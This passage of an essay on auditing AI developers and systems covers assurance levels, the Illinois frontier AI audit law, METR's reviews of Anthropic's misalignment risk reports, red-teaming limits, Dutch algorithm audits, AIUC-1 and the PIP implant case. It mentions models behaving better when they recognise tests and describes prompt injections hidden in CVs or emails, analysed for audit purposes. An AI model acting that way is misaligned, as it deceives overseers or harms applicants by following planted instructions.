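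The second argument for an outside auditor is that a developer has conflicting incentives when it judges whether its own model is safe enough while trying to release it before competitors release theirs. Colleagues who have worked together for months may also stop voicing doubts. Brundage and colleagues point out that government institutes in the UK and the US found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outsiders notice problems insiders miss, but weaker evidence for auditing whole companies, since the institutes were testing models.

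Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would gain from more demand for audits. Not all the authors endorse every claim in the paper.

### What the auditor examines

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as fraud, cyberattacks or help with making a biological weapon
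- unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent that permanently deletes important files or resists human control
- failures of information security, including the theft of weights or customers' data, and tampering with a model
- "emergent social phenomena", meaning harms that grow out of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm

To check the list, they compared it with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The list covered every incident except those that involved no frontier system, such as crashes of self-driving cars, and those that did no very significant harm. The second exception weakens the result, because it excludes the minor harms that such a list would be most likely to miss.

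For each kind of risk, the auditor verifies the company's claims and judges its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. If a developer states that staff review every alert from its monitoring software within a day, the auditor can pick some alerts and check when someone opened them. Even if the claim is true, the auditor might conclude that a day is too long for an agent that can do serious damage in an hour.

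The evidence comes from the company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance. The digital systems include the models, the filters and instructions around them, and the security software that protects them. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of it. The auditor compares the computing power the company has with the uses it reports, which Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting. A large amount left over could mean an undisclosed training run or just poor records. Governance covers who decides on a release, how the company responds to incidents and whether staff feel able to object. It also helps the auditor judge the other evidence, because a risk assessment deserves less trust if its writer's bonus depended on the launch.

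### Four levels of assurance

Companies won't always give auditors enough time or access to examine all this, and readers need to know how thorough an audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whether it is good or bad for the company.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
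|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company states | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the models' internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing power; staff in several departments | That the areas not sampled resemble those that were, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
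| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside all the models; training data; relevant internal messages; the right to examine any process or decision | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, inspections of hardware and unannounced visits by several independent teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or found a flaw in well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

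The higher levels of the scale are meant to detect deception as well as error. An auditor at AAL-1 can find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, or an obvious gap between a policy and the documents meant to carry it out. At AAL-2 the auditor can also catch carelessness, such as reporting only the better test results. But a company that set out to hide a model could probably do so at either level. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, and only AAL-4 is meant to satisfy someone who assumes the company will cheat whenever it can. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements between rival states, such as the United States and China, in which neither side would take the other's word.

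When they wrote in January 2026, only AAL-1 was in use. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of that year if companies and auditors invested in ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. If large investments began soon, they expected AAL-3 in early 2027 at the earliest and AAL-4 in late 2027 at the earliest. Some of the technology for giving auditors secure access existed, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried it together only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

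They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, before long, AAL-2 for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and the two higher levels cost several million dollars a year.

The reason for auditing developers is that tests of one system can mislead people about the company, yet an AAL-1 audit examines only one system. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it reveals relatively little about the company and that some other professions wouldn't call it an audit. They defend it as better than self-assessment, which is fair, but a reader who wants to know about stolen weights or internal models needs at least AAL-2.

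### The audit Illinois requires

Illinois became the first state to make frontier developers pay for an audit when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026.

The audit applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also together have had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The company that developed the CV tool's language model might qualify, but the vendor that rents the model would not.

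The audit criteria are the requirements in section 10 of the Act. The developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. Section 10 also requires a public report with each new model and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because of that prohibition, the audit covers the developer's safety claims as well as its procedures.

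In a signed report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend how to comply better. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff real authority over them. The report also covers who took part in the audit, their conflicts of interest, their method and the kinds of information they saw.

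Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier safety. It must also have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and take no notes. The Act doesn't mention access to models, so an auditor who wanted to test an unreleased model would have to argue that it counts as necessary material.

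Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but normally must describe and justify what it removed. The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. The Act gives them no express right to the full report. However, it exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected that the agency or the Attorney General might obtain one.

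If a developer skips the audit or violates its own framework, the Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. No one else can sue. An auditor's report of a serious violation of the framework would give the state evidence for such a case. The penalties are small, though, since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered and roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost.

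A company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Law firms' summaries give different dates because parts of the Act start at different times. For example, large developers must file a statement identifying their owners and contacts from 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor. An auditor who started work in January 2028 would therefore have very little compliance with the framework to examine. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit.

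Apart from its audit requirement, the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither of those laws has an equivalent audit. In California and New York, a developer publishes its framework, and officials have to use its reports, incidents and whistleblowers to work out whether it does what it promised. Since the same few companies operate in all three states, the published Illinois audit reports should be useful to officials in the other two.

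The Act doesn't specify a level of assurance. One auditor could spend three weeks reading documents, another could spend six months interviewing staff, and both could conclude that the developer had substantially complied. The difference would appear in the description of the method, so a customer who read only the summary would probably miss it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

No auditor has yet reported under the Illinois law, so the best examples come from voluntary reviews. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has written several for Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues count the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the earliest AAL-1 audits.

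In August 2026 the company published Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which includes a long argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from this cause was low as of July. It divided the argument into eight smaller claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is expected to do little harm.
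3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations is expected to do little harm, even if Anthropic hasn't noticed it.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-dependent misalignment.
6. They are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from general misalignment that nobody has noticed.
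7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Dividing the argument into separate claims lets an auditor accept one and reject another. Anthropic also listed reasons it might be wrong. For instance, its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and so behave better in tests than in real use.

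*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) presents METR's October assessment. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusion. To check whether Anthropic had described that evidence correctly, they would have needed tests or records of their own. In that respect the review falls short even of AAL-1, in which auditors test the system themselves. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR much wider access.

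METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. A more capable model would therefore remove most of the grounds for METR's agreement, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

METR was much less satisfied with the argument. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. If a method would lead to a finding of "low risk" either way, that finding is very weak evidence that the risk is low. An auditor asked only whether the conclusion was correct could have said yes without mentioning these problems.

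Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, but removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company, but none to their conclusions. Anthropic had, however, withheld some examples from the public version of its own report. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider who read only the published report would have been too reassured. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need confidential information because public information is often misleading, as it was here.

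METR's reviews of another part of Anthropic's argument, on the danger of AI automating research and development, also distinguish the conclusion from the reasons for it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company hadn't adequately supported that conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on extensive non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An auditor under the Illinois law should check whether models may have crossed such thresholds, since the thresholds belong in a developer's framework.

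For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. Brundage and colleagues see comparison between companies as one of the main benefits of auditing, because an auditor who has seen good monitoring at one developer will notice when another lacks it.

### Missing standards and scarce auditors

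METR's dispute with Anthropic over what counts as adequate evidence was a matter of judgement, because no standard specifies how much evidence is enough to rule out misalignment. Brundage and colleagues concede that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for frontier audits. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these mostly govern how to plan the work and gather evidence, and don't cover how closely a developer should watch its agents.

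Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors can start with existing laws, international standards, industry good practice and the companies' own commitments, and have experts fill the gaps. They also want auditors to write down their questions, measures and criteria before they see any results. That would stop an auditor from relaxing the criteria for a client, but one auditor's criteria could still be stricter than another's.

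The objection applies much more to judging whether a developer's procedures were good enough than to checking whether the developer followed them. To check whether a developer followed its release procedure in May, an auditor needs only the procedure and the records from that month, but judging the procedure itself depends on a standard. For the next few years, readers should probably trust auditors' findings about what companies did more than auditors' opinions about whether it was sufficient.

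The shortage of auditors is a harder objection to answer. Audits require people who understand frontier models, information security and corporate governance, and often a specialist field such as biological weapons. Many of the people who know the models best own shares in the companies that make them. METR wrote at least four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, which suggests that few organisations can do this work.

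Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for parts of it. The lead auditor could not own shares in the company. Someone who had recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit. They also propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to inspect their work, like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. These are sensible plans, but accreditation doesn't create experts, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If there aren't enough good auditors by then, developers will probably hire large accounting firms with little experience of AI safety, which could satisfy the Act by contracting a few people with that experience.

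### Everyday harm, and gaps in the framework

Suppose the language model marks down women who have taken time off to raise children, and a thousand vendors have built hiring tools on it. This would harm a great many people, but an auditor working under the Illinois Act would have no reason to look for it, because lost interviews don't meet the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, however many there are. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

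Brundage and colleagues intend a broader scope that includes fraud, breaches of privacy and emotional dependence on chatbots. They note that the California and New York laws omit emergent social phenomena entirely. They would leave out slower changes in society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, but they don't object to others auditing for these. Biased scoring could count as unintended behaviour if the harm was large enough, but they don't discuss hiring.

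Their main answer is that audits of developers are one layer among several. Fixing a problem in the model fixes it in every product built on that model, but other auditors still have to examine how companies use those products. This describes an ideal system but doesn't settle who should get the money and the experts when both are short. A state that has just created an expensive annual audit for catastrophic risk may be slow to fund another for recruitment software. The retailer would get little from either report on its supplier's supplier, and would still have to count its own rejections.

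The remaining objection is that a developer largely writes its own audit criteria. Illinois lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to do about each. Mowshowitz reports a dispute over how Anthropic has used this kind of freedom. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the company had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its main safety policy, and that the new document had no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

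Amodei's defence has some merit, because a company that can't revise a bad rule quickly may be less safe. But flexibility for the developer leaves the auditor with less to check. If a framework states that managers will "consider" the risks before staff use a new model, the auditor can confirm little more than that they did so. A company that promised to keep every new model from staff until it had passed certain tests would be more likely to fail its audit than one that promised nothing, which gives companies a reason to avoid such promises.

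Brundage and colleagues anticipate the problem. They want auditors to judge a company against the law and good industry practice as well as its own policies, to choose their own measures, and to widen the audit if they find something worrying. METR's October review shows the value of that freedom, since its most important criticism concerned the quality of Anthropic's methods, not a broken promise. An Illinois auditor has less freedom. The Act requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, which a determined auditor could use to expose a framework with little substance, but the recommendations it calls for concern how to comply with section 10. An auditor who thought a developer's danger thresholds were far too high would have no obvious place in the report to object.

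## Whether capability evaluations and red-teaming can replace an audit

An auditor could read every page of a frontier developer's safety framework and still not know how the developer's model responds to a CV with instructions hidden in white text. Someone has to test the model with such a CV. People who would replace audits with tests generalise from cases like this one. They argue that only running a system reveals what it does, and that money spent on reading policies and interviewing managers would do more good if spent on better tests. Tests are also quick, and a second tester can repeat them to check the result.

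Those who think capability evaluations can't replace an audit argue that a model's score is weak evidence about the system in which a company uses it. Davis and colleagues cite an estimate that 57% of the measures used in responsible AI apply to the model and only 3% to the full system. They draw a comparison with aviation, where two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. They attribute the crashes mainly to the manufacturer changing the control software without adequate review and to the pilots not being trained to deal with the resulting errors. Testing the software alone wouldn't have revealed the gap in the pilots' training.

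### What a test result proves

Suppose the vendor of the CV-screening tool tests the language model on 1,000 CVs, and it extracts the dates of employment correctly from 980. The score is 98%, with a 95% interval of about 97% to 99%. That interval accounts for chance in the choice of CVs, but it applies to the retailer only if the retailer's applicants send CVs like the ones in the test. If all the test CVs were typed documents, but a fifth of real applicants send a photograph of a printed page, and the model extracts the dates correctly from only 80% of those, its accuracy in use is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 80%, or 94.4%. The vendor's figure would then be correct for the test CVs but too high for the retailer's applicants.

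The score also measures only one ability. A model that reads every date correctly may still give too much weight to a gap between two dates, and the retailer may set the cut-off so high that this accuracy hardly matters.

A single red-team finding can disprove a vendor's claim. If the vendor says that its tool ignores instructions hidden in CVs, one CV that gets full marks because of such instructions shows that the claim is false. The finding applies only to the version and settings that the red team attacked, so a trick that works on the model alone may fail against the vendor's filters. It also doesn't show how many applicants would try the trick.

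Finding no failures proves much less. Suppose a certain kind of hidden instruction works once in 10,000 attempts. A red team that makes 500 attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing it work, while someone with a program that submits 50,000 variations has a 99% chance. Both figures assume that the person testing has thought of this kind of instruction. Red-teamers try the attacks they can think of, and an applicant may later find one they hadn't considered. So 299 failed attacks don't put a limit on the failure rate, although the vendor's 299 pairs of CVs could do so for career breaks.

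Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, as Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report. If a model is more careful during tests, running more of the same tests only measures the careful behaviour more precisely. An auditor can partly address this by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary use, which means asking for those logs as well as the test scores.

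### What the tests leave out

Suppose the vendor states in its risk file that it relies on recruiters to correct bad scores. An evaluator can estimate how often the tool gets a score wrong. But if the retailer's logs show that recruiters overruled only three of 40,000 scores last year, the safeguard hardly exists, and testing the model would not reveal that.

The language model could pass every evaluation while the tool had other faults that were just as serious and just as invisible to a tester. An engineer who has left the vendor may still be able to log in and change the scoring instructions. Complaints from applicants may go to a mailbox that nobody reads. The vendor's contract may let the model company replace the model without notice, and there may be nobody with the authority to switch the tool off at the weekend.

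Other kinds of test could find most of these faults, as with the New York State Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline. An auditor could ask the former engineer to try the old password, or send invented applications through the retailer's whole process and see which lead to an interview. Capability evaluations and red-teaming miss these faults because testers usually use them on a model, or on a product in a laboratory. A tester who also examined the vendor's staff, contracts and complaints would be doing much of an audit.

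### Three conditions taken from aviation

Aerospace companies have audited how the parts of an aircraft work together since the 1960s. Davis and colleagues took three conditions from these system integration audits and compared them with the AI literature:

- the auditor is independent and comes from outside the organisation
- the process is systematic and traceable, and follows a standard or certification framework
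- the evidence comes from the level at which the fault occurs, so a possible fault in the whole system requires a test of the whole system

Davis and colleagues selected the 58 documents in their review because they met the third condition. Most failed the first, since most of the examiners were neither external nor independent. Even fewer met the second, as fewer than 5% of the documents (at most two) referred to an established standard or certification. At most two documents could therefore have met all three conditions.

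Two-thirds of the documents proposed an auditing method without applying an existing one. Very few examined faults that arise where components meet, even though the documents were chosen because they looked beyond the model. Six covered compatibility, such as whether software versions match, and five covered completeness. Only four covered oversight, meaning who has the authority to make a decision and whether they use it.

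Davis and colleagues conclude that such audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits. That is fair for the research literature but may not be true of commercial auditors. The team searched mainly academic databases in November 2024 and left out ISO's standards, so it could easily have missed work by certification companies.

The review also helps explain why researchers so often test the model, which is frequently the only part they can reach. When researchers audited AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied some of the training data and models, which limited what both the company and its auditors could examine. An auditor of the CV vendor would face the same difficulty with the language model.

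### What interviews can catch

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure for checking both how an organisation builds a system and how well the system works. They call this assurance and use "audit" only for a narrower check of outcomes after release, although ISO's definition of an audit would cover both.

The assessor first identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and members of affected communities. Each answers questions about the stages of the system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring after launch. The assessor also collects data, source code, models and documents. The assessor then uses a table of good practice to grade the process and the outcome of each activity separately, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives the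 whole system one of four ratings. One of these is for cases where the assessor had too little access to judge, so that a lack of evidence isn't mistaken for a good result.

Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. They interviewed four people at a large private company about a tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already withdrawn. They also interviewed seven people at a public agency about a tool to help allocate housing assistance, which was still being tested.

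The company built the tagging tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the staff it was meant to help, and one of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that model, and people struggled to answer questions about decisions made long before.

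Testing either model would not have revealed any of these problems. The tagging tool could have tagged 99% of documents correctly and still been useless to its intended users.

The trials are weaker evidence for the procedure as a whole, because Kim and colleagues collected no data, model results or documents in either of them, and so tested only the half that depends on interviews. They couldn't have detected a biased model or checked the interviewees' memories against the files. They also didn't compare the procedure with another method, so a less structured conversation with the same eleven people might have revealed as much.

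Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, who hadn't used the procedure, also gave their first impressions of it after a ten-minute presentation. Most found it comprehensive and thought experienced assessors could learn it easily. Some warned that assessors might judge the same system differently, and that mistakes could be serious with a risky system. One expert considered the procedure too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a car company couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such an examination by outsiders. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the university centre that helped to fund the research.

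### Nine Dutch algorithms

*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) was an early attempt to audit whole systems in government use. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the Dutch government spends money and carries out its policies, favoured algorithms with large effects on people and a high risk of misuse, so the results don't represent the government's algorithms in general. Only two of the nine were technically complex. The others were decision trees, data-matching programs and similar tools that many people wouldn't call AI.

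The criteria came from a framework the court developed in 2021. According to the court's full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), the criteria covered governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, with ethical questions spread across all four. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any of the most important points.

| Algorithm | Result | Main reasons for falling short |
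|---|---|---|
| Decides whether some applicants are medically fit to drive | Met the criteria | |
| Matches traffic offences to the vehicle owner's address | Met the criteria | |
| Alerts councils to welfare payments that need checking | Met the criteria | |
| Sorts applications for COVID-19 business support | Fell short | Weak IT controls |
| Assesses applications for housing benefit | Fell short | Weak IT controls |
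| Assesses applications for state pensions | Fell short | Weak IT controls |
| Predicts where and when crime is likely (police) | Fell short | No checks for bias, no privacy assessment, weak IT controls |
| Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Fell short | No clear agreements with the outside supplier, weak IT controls |
| Checks the quality of passport photographs | Fell short | The agency could not check its supplier's software; no privacy assessment |

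None of the six organisations that fell short could show that only authorised staff had access to the algorithm and its data. A capability evaluation would have missed this weakness, which affects every other result because a good test score means little if unknown people can change the program afterwards.

The court's method had the opposite weakness. The court found that most of the organisations hadn't checked for bias, and concluded that it couldn't rule bias out. The agency didn't even know which features the passport software used, and the court did not establish whether the software rejects photographs of some groups more often than others. Someone could have found that out by running a few thousand photographs through the software and comparing the rejection rates, much as Buolamwini and Gebru did with facial analysis.

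Several of the organisations disputed the findings. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the responsible minister objected that the court had judged the police algorithm against general privacy law rather than the separate law that governs police data. The police had concluded that this separate law didn't require a privacy assessment for the crime-prediction system. A test score wouldn't have resolved that dispute, because it was about the criteria. The police later stopped using the system. In March 2026 the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026), the justice ministry, answered parliamentary questions about a newspaper report that the police had dropped it quietly.

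Later audits found some of the same gaps. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems they were using or had used. They hadn't weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public register of algorithms.

In 2026 the court returned to the police to examine iTrechter, software that compares data from sensors such as number-plate cameras with profiles of criminal behaviour. When a car matches a profile, officers decide whether to stop it. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, its report on the justice ministry, covers 48 risks and finds that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. A prosecutor must approve each profile, which may run for at most a year. But the police had not carried out the privacy assessment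 the law required.

The team that the court studied also kept no record of what its matches led to, so nobody could work out how many matches officers had acted on or how many of those had produced a result. Even if the cameras read every number plate correctly and the software applied every profile as written, the police wouldn't know whether iTrechter helped them catch criminals. The court added in its answers to members of parliament, *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026), that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can happen when innocent behaviour that is common in one group resembles a criminal profile.

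Another Dutch case shows why an auditor may need to know where a system's data came from. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that government inspectors found errors in the software that the probation service used to predict reoffending. The software relied on old data about Swedish prisoners, and in most cases it underestimated the risk, particularly for drug users and people with serious psychological problems. The service stopped using it. Comparing predictions with what Dutch offenders later did could reveal an error like this, but the probation service would need to know the source of the data to correct it.

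### Combining tests with an examination of controls

Some newer schemes require both kinds of evidence. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, such as answering customers or changing records. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched it in 2025 as a kind of "SOC 2 for AI agents". It has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

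American companies that buy software often ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report. An independent accounting firm examines the supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, other matters such as confidentiality and privacy. For a type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the controls are well designed on a given date. For a type 2 report, they also examine whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. At the CV vendor, they might check whether everyone with access to the scoring instructions still works there. They would probably find that the engineer who left in spring still has access, but the check wouldn't show how the model responds to hidden text.

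Suppose the vendor adds an agent that reads applicants' emails and books their interviews. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls that would apply to it, including limits on an agent's data access based on the user's role and the task, and safeguards against exposing one customer's data to another. AIUC-1 also requires adversarial tests, a form of red-teaming. In the wording LatticeFlow AI quotes, "qualified third parties" must conduct these tests, so the vendor can't rely on its own engineers.

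Fieldguide's *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit* explains that testers attack the deployed system by trying to make an agent follow hidden instructions, leak data through its work or invent a citation. In the vendor's case, a tester could send an email with instructions for the agent to forward other applicants' CVs.

| | SOC 2 examination | AIUC-1 controls | AIUC-1 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
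| Object | The supplier's controls over its services and customers' data | Policies and safeguards for the AI agent | The agent as deployed |
| Example at the CV vendor | Did the vendor remove access when an engineer left? | Is there a limit on which CVs the agent can open? | Does a hidden instruction make the agent forward a CV? |
| Who does it | An independent accounting firm | An outside auditor | Qualified outside testers |
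| How often | Usually every year | Every year | Every three months |

Fieldguide describes AIUC-1 as an addition to SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, not a replacement for them. This division of work is sensible. If the agent forwards the CV, the testers have shown that a safeguard failed, and the auditor can use the vendor's records to find out whether the limit on access was missing, badly designed or switched off. If the agent refuses, the auditor can still use the access rules as evidence that a more convincing email would do only limited damage.

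A customer should check that both reports cover the product it is buying. Even when an agent is certified, the tests it passed have the same limits as any other red-teaming. *What to Make of AIUC-1* cautions that the certificate's weight will depend on how the scheme is run and whether the market accepts it. Much of the published description of AIUC-1 comes from companies that sell audits, tests or compliance software. Determining whether certified agents cause less harm would require figures on incidents.

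### Which audit questions need tests

Capability evaluations and red-teaming can't replace an audit. Auditors need test results, their own or someone else's, to determine what a system does, but they also need records and interviews to learn what people decided, what they promised and who had the authority. To find out whether a safeguard works, they usually need both kinds of evidence.

| Question about the CV tool | Evidence that can answer it |
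|---|---|
| Does the model read employment dates correctly? | A test on CVs like those the retailer receives |
| Can a hidden instruction raise a score? | Red-teaming of the deployed tool. One success proves that it can, but repeated failure leaves the question open |
| Does the tool penalise career breaks? | Tests on matched pairs of CVs before release, then a count of real decisions |
| Do recruiters correct bad scores? | Logs and observation, and a few deliberately wrong scores to see whether anyone notices |
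| Who can change the scoring instructions? | Access lists, and an attempt to log in with an expired account |
| Does anyone act on complaints? | The history of past complaints, and a test complaint |
| Can the supplier change the model without notice? | The contract, and records of earlier changes |
| Why did the vendor accept the remaining risk? | Dated minutes, and interviews with the people who decided |

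A vendor's records sometimes conflict with red-team results. For example, the records may include a signed approval for a filter meant to block hidden instructions, but a red team gets past it within hours. The auditor should accept the red team's finding about the filter and ask the person who signed the approval what they checked.

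## Whether sound procedures mean a safe system

The CV vendor could have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, test every release for bias and keep minutes of every decision, and its tool could still mark down women who took career breaks. Defenders of management audits would reply that no certificate guarantees a faultless product, but that good procedures make faults rarer and help a company correct the remaining ones sooner. Critics answer that a company can pass every year while its product harms people, and can then use the certificate to deflect questions. Some commenters to NTIA warned of box-ticking and of "audit-washing", a term Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined for using weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system's performance or risks.

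The vendor in this example may not be following the procedures it showed the auditor, or it may be following them and still missing the fault. An auditor can guard against deception by comparing the vendor's records with evidence the vendor doesn't control. If the vendor is honest but has missed the fault, the auditor needs better tests or stricter criteria.

### The PIP breast implants

The best-known case of deception concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that made silicone breast implants. EU law put the implants in the highest risk class for medical devices, so PIP needed a notified body to audit its quality system. It appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that didn't meet quality standards. About 300,000 women had received the implants, according to the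 German broadcaster DW's report *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017).

PIP's documents described an approved silicone. TÜV announced all eight of its factory visits between 1998 and 2008, which gave staff time to hide the industrial silicone. TÜV didn't test finished implants or read the company's purchase records.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. PIP was insolvent by then. Schmitt argued that if TÜV had checked the delivery notes and invoices, it would have found that PIP wasn't using an approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the law on medical devices required of a notified body.

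In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations, including checking that the manufacturer followed its approved quality system and deciding whether the certificate could remain in force.

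The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices. It left national law to determine whether those people could claim damages from a notified body that had culpably failed in its duties. The barristers Palmer and Campbell explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that the court sent the question of liability back to the national courts, so DW went too far in reporting that it had found TÜV not responsible. TÜV had already had "a nightmare time" in the national courts, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *European Court Weighs In On TÜV Rheinland PIP Case* (2017).

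PIP, which critics of management audits often cite, wrote down good procedures and ignored them. The case is therefore weak evidence about companies that follow their procedures, but it does show that an auditor can visit for ten years without noticing that a company isn't following its own. TÜV may not have needed a laboratory to find out, because it could have compared the amount of approved silicone PIP bought with the number of implants it sold.

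The EU has since changed the rules. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which it adopted in April 2017, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices.

### How an AI company could do the same

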